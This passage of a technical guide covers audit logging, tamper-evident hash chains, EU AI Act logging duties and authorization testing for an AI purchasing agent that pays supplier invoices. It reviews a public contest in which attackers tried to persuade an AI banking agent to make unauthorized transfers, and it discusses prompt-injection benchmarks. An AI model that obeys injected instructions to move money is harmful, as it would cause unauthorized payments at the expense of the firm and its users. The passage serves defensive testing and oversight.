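| Operation identifier | op-7f3a | op-61c9 |
| Originator | Purchasing agent, with its certificate number and software hash | The same agent |
| User | Priya, through her signed message "Pay invoice 1182" at 14:05 | None, since a schedule started the run |
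| Exact request | Transfer €4,800.00 to account 40017732 for invoice 1182, with the request's digest | Transfer €900.00 to account 40017732 for invoice 1179, with the request's digest |
| Policy version | 14 | 14 |
| Attributes and their sources | Supplier registered (supplier register), user present (identity service), daily total €4,800 (gateway) | Supplier registered (supplier register), run unattended (identity service), daily total €900 (gateway) |
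| Decision and rule | Allow, under "pay-registered-suppliers" | Deny, under "user-must-be-present" |
| Consent evidence | Priya's passkey signature at 14:08 and the terms she saw | None, because the policy had already refused the payment |
| Result | Assertion issued, valid until 14:10 | No assertion |
| Effect | Bank confirmed the transfer at 14:09 (entry 50322) | No transfer with this identifier in the bank's records at 08:00 (entry 50140) |

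With the attributes and the policy version, an investigator can rerun the policy engine and should get the same decision. The firm therefore has to keep every old version of its policy. The record also needs each attribute's source, because a mistake in the supplier register needs a different fix from a fault in the identity service. If a language model supplied an attribute, the record must contain the model's answer, since a second run may give a different one, as often happened with MetaPermit. The purchasing agent's explanation of the payment can go into a separate field, so that nobody mistakes it for a verified fact.

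The effect becomes known only after the decision, so the gateway adds it as a new entry with the same operation identifier and leaves the first entry unchanged. The gateway should save the decision before it releases the assertion. In Open Agent Passport, the authorization system that *Before the Tool Call* describes, the log write takes about 9 milliseconds and runs after the engine returns its decision. This saves a little time, but a crash before the write finishes could leave an allowed call without a record.

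Refusals need the same detail. Surapani and colleagues point out that users cannot contest a refusal if the system cannot explain it. Priya can see from the record for invoice 1179 that the payment failed because nobody was present, so she can request it again from her desk.

### Broken rules and missing checks

Jiang and colleagues distinguish between an action that breaks a rule and an expected check that is absent from the record, which they call a silent failure. The difference is visible in the log entries for three payments above €1,000:

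| Expected entry | Invoice 1182 | Invoice 1191 | Invoice 1196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin check | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Policy check | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Consent | Approved | Refused | No entry |
| Bank's confirmation | Paid | Paid | Paid |

The log for invoice 1191 contains a refusal followed by a payment, so a search for that combination finds the problem. The same search misses invoice 1196 because every entry for it records a success. The missing consent shows up only when somebody compares the entries with a list of the checks required for a transfer of this size.

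The firm can derive that list from the policy version in force at the time, since the required checks depend on the request. A transfer of €900, for example, needs no consent entry. The comparison should start from the bank's list of completed transfers, because a payment that bypassed the gateway may have left no entries there. For each transfer, a program looks up the operation identifier and reports any expected check without an entry. It also reports transfers that have no identifier.

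An entry can be missing even though the check ran. The gateway may have asked Priya for consent and then failed to save her answer. If the gateway numbers entries consecutively and assigns each number before saving the entry, a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

Jiang and colleagues allow different responses to the two failures. For invoice 1191, the firm would ask for the money back and find out why Priya's refusal did not stop the payment. For invoice 1196, it should also suspend other payments that take the same route, since they may have skipped the check too.

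Many organizations may be unable to make this comparison. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

### Making changes to the log detectable

An attacker who takes over part of the system may try to alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

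```
h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ entry(n))
```

If someone changes the amount in entry 50317, its hash no longer matches the stored value, and neither do the hashes of later entries. However, an attacker with full control of the log could recalculate all of them. The firm can make such changes detectable by sending the newest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. Entries written since the last hash was sent remain vulnerable, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

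Surapani and colleagues recommend combining hash chains with storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. They also cite a NIST concept paper that calls for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. The firm's gateway should therefore write the log on a machine that the purchasing agent cannot access. A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the comparison with the bank's list is still necessary.

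### Sharing records without sharing too much

The firm, the payments company and the bank each keep their own logs, which an investigator may have to combine. Jiang and colleagues favor a shared format for this purpose and mention OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI as an example, without endorsing them. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for reporting what software does, so that tools from different makers can read the same records. Its generative AI conventions are still experimental, so the firm should record which version it uses and agree with its partners on names for any missing fields, such as the policy version or consent evidence.

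Even with a shared format, all three companies need to log the same operation identifier to show which entries belong together, because their clocks may differ and two payments can have the same amount. Surapani and colleagues consider PROV-DM, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, the most mature vocabulary for describing the links between steps. It can record that one agent acted on behalf of another, so an investigator can follow these links from the bank transfer back to Priya.

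A complete log is also a privacy risk because it may contain the user's whole task, personal data the agent retrieved and details from access tokens, which makes it valuable to an attacker. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the data is kept. For instance, the firm could let Priya's manager see amounts and decisions, but allow access to the text of her messages only in formal investigations.

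Deleting personal data from a hash-chained log would break the chain. The firm can avoid this by keeping the data in a separate store and putting only a keyed hash of it in the log. A keyed hash is safer than an ordinary one, which anyone could use to test guesses at a short value such as an account number. When the retention period ends, the firm deletes the data and its key, and the chain stays intact.

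The firm should share less detail than it keeps. Jiang and colleagues advise against putting raw information about the local device or a history of the user's behavior into admission assertions. The bank needs to know that the policy allowed the payment, and a policy reference can show that without revealing how often Priya's agent has failed a check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

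- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- supporting the provider's monitoring after the system reaches the market
- letting organizations that use the system monitor its operation

Remote biometric identification systems must also record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

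Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organization that uses a high-risk system must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

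High-risk systems under the Act include some covered by the product laws in Annex I and some intended for the uses in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Surapani and colleagues stress that an Annex III use does not automatically make a system high-risk. For example, the Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks without materially influencing a decision, unless they profile people. An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could well be.

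Neither logging duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation from July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the Annex III date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, links the new timetable to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain both logging articles.

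Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also keeps data protection law in force, so the six-month minimum does not allow a firm to store unlimited personal data.

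The EU AI Act does not require a hash chain, a gateway or any particular log format. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work shared by people and AI systems, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Article 12 does not mention delegation, so this is a proposed interpretation, not an established duty. The firm's records would partly satisfy this interpretation because they show who requested and approved each payment.

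### Testing one check at a time

The firm should test the gateway with the bank's test service before making real payments. The firm starts with a request that should pass and changes one detail at a time, because if a request had both a forged origin and an unregistered supplier, the origin check would refuse it even if the supplier check was broken.

| Change to the valid request for €4,800 | What it tests | Expected result |
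|---|---|---|
| None | The complete process | One transfer |
| Exactly €1,000, without consent | The consent threshold | One transfer and no prompt |
| €1,000.01, without consent | The consent threshold | The gateway asks Priya |
| A key that is not in the register | Origin | Refusal |
| An unregistered supplier | Permission | Refusal |
| An unattended run | Execution context | Refusal |
| An approval that is 11 minutes old | Expiry of consent | A new prompt |
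| A different amount after the agent signs | The agent's signature | Refusal by the gateway |
| A different account after the gateway signs | The request's digest | Refusal by the bank |
| A second copy of the agent's request | The one-time number | Refusal by the gateway |
| A second copy of the assertion | The bank's list of used identifiers | Refusal by the bank |
| A direct call to the payments company's tool server | A side path | Refusal |
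| Policy service switched off | Failing closed | Refusal, and no transfer after the service returns |
| Bank's reply lost | Safe retries | At most one transfer, with the outcome unknown until the bank confirms it |

Each test should check the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal itself. For example, a transfer of €10,000.01 exceeds both the single-payment limit and the supplier's daily limit. If an administrator accidentally set the single-payment limit to €100,000, the daily limit would still block the transfer and hide the mistake. The firm can detect such overlaps by switching off one check at a time in a test copy and checking whether the corresponding test then fails.

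Simultaneous requests need their own test, for which He and Yu's tests of single-use grants are a useful model.

The firm also needs to measure two error rates separately, the share of forbidden requests that the gateway admits and the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. A single accuracy figure would hide serious faults. If 990 of 1,000 test requests were legitimate, a gateway that admitted everything would be 99% accurate, even though it admitted all 10 forbidden requests.

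### The Open Agent Passport trial

*Before the Tool Call* reports a trial of Open Agent Passport with real attackers. The system gives each agent a signed credential that lists its permitted actions and their limits. A policy engine checks each tool call against that credential before the tool runs. APort Technologies, which develops the system, set up a public contest in which participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. The hardest of the five levels carried a $5,000 prize.

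By March 2026, the contest had produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. The engine denied 2,419 requests, or 54.5%. In 1,453 of these cases, the agent's credential did not include the requested capability, and in 412 the recipient was not allowed. Another 173 requests had missing fields or values of the wrong type.

The main comparison is between the easiest and hardest levels, which used the same model and interface but different policies:

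| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Policy decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Requests denied | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Under the permissive policy, which allowed nearly everything, 202 attempts never reached the policy engine. The paper attributes this to the model's refusal to request a transfer, but seven of the 202 were successful attacks made before the engine was fully connected. The model therefore appears to have stopped at most 195 attempts, about a quarter of the total, so its refusals were a weak defence.

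In a separate benchmark of 1,000 requests to the cloud service, the median decision took 53 milliseconds and 99% took less than 77 milliseconds, excluding the network trip between the client and the service. Local checks were slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each one had to start a Python process. Either delay is negligible when processing an invoice.

The attackers volunteered and chose their own levels, so the trial was not a randomized experiment. Most relied on persuasion instead of attacking the software or protocol. The contest did not test consent, because the system's option to escalate a request to a person was specified but not yet implemented. The paper's author, Uchi Uchibeke, founded APort and has a commercial interest in the result.

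#### What zero successes can show

Zero successes in 879 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁸⁷⁹. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^879 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034
```

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.34%, or one success in roughly 294 attempts. An attacker who can automate thousands of attempts could exploit a rate that low.

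The attempts were probably not independent, which weakens the evidence. The two levels in the table account for 1,667 attempts, more than the 1,151 sessions in the whole contest, so some sessions must have included more than one attempt. A participant who repeats a failed idea adds little new information. If the 879 attempts gave only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, the upper limit would be about 1%.

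Repeating a test reveals especially little when the rules are fixed, because the same request always gets the same answer. Remaining faults are more likely to involve unusual inputs, side paths or the software around the engine, so varied tests are more useful than many similar ones.

#### Legitimate requests

The trial does not show how often the system refuses legitimate requests. The paper describes the restrictive policy as having no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the engine would have refused every transfer, including genuine ones. Stopping all 879 attacks under that policy therefore does not show that the engine can distinguish attacks from legitimate requests.

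The three middle levels would be more informative if their policies allowed some transfers. They account for the remaining 1,940 decisions, including 503 denials, but the paper does not report their attack success rates. The contest also did not include genuine customers whose requests should have passed. The malformed requests are another reason to include such customers. The paper considers these requests consistent with deliberate attacks, but an agent can also omit a required field when it tries to carry out a genuine request.

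For its own test, the firm could run last year's roughly 1,000 legitimate payments above €1,000 through the policy check without sending them to the bank. If the gateway allowed all of them, the same calculation would put the upper limit on wrongful refusals at about 0.3%, or three payments a year. To show that the rate is below 1%, the firm would need at least 299 legitimate requests with no wrongful refusals. The test should include payments to new suppliers and for unusual invoices, because strict rules are most likely to block these.

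### Testing what an agent could still do

Even if the purchasing agent completes 1,000 test tasks without making a forbidden payment, its credential might still allow payments to any account. The agent may have had no reason to make a forbidden payment during the tests, but an injected instruction could give it one.

Zhou and Zhang argue that benchmarks should measure the unauthorized effects an agent could still cause, as well as those it did cause. They separate attempts outside the agent's authority into blocked requests and completed violations, and count permitted plans that the system wrongly rejects. They would find unused authority by comparing an agent's permissions with what different plans for the same task need. A benchmark should accept any plan that stays within the user's authorization, since there may be several good ways to complete a task.

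Zhou and Zhang also want tests to include conditions that rarely occur in normal runs, such as simultaneous retries while a user withdraws permission, or a credential that loses a restriction from the original policy. They see AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark that measures completed tasks and successful attacks separately, as a starting point. Surapani and colleagues add that an injection test should measure how much authority a malicious instruction could use if the agent obeyed it. By that standard, an agent that can only read a calendar is safer than one that can transfer money, even if both follow the same share of malicious instructions. Surapani and colleagues found no standard benchmark that scores defences this way.

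The firm can test for unused authority by taking the agent out of the process. In the bank's test environment, a tester uses the payments agent's credential directly and requests transfers that the policy forbids:

| Direct request with the payments agent's credential | Policy | Bank's response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to Hallberg Paper, with a valid assertion | Permits | Accepts | Correct |
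| €4,800 to Hallberg Paper, without an assertion | Forbids | Refuses | Correct |
| €50 to an unregistered account, without an assertion | Forbids | Accepts | Unauthorized effect remains possible |

The third result could occur if the bank required assertions only for larger payments. A test of the purchasing agent might never reveal this, because none of the agent's tasks involve a payment that large.

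This method finds only the effects that somebody thinks to test for. A tool may do things that its description omits, such as sending data to another service. Zhou and Zhang warn that an update can add such behavior without changing the tool's name or arguments. The firm should monitor the tool's network traffic during the test and repeat the test after each update.

### Acceptance checklist

Before the purchasing agent makes real payments, the firm should confirm that:

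- an investigator can choose any payment from the bank's list and reconstruct the decision from the records
- the daily comparison detects a consent entry that a tester has deliberately left out
- a change to an old log entry produces a mismatch with the auditor's copy of the hash
- every test request gets the expected result for the expected reason, and switching off a check makes its test fail
- altered and replayed requests never cause a changed or second transfer
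- the bank refuses requests from every side path on the firm's list
- no transfer goes through while the policy service or log is unavailable
- the rate of wrongful refusals is below a limit the firm set before the test
- the payments agent's credential cannot make a payment that the policy forbids
- a named employee will repeat the tests after any change to a tool, policy, credential or network rule
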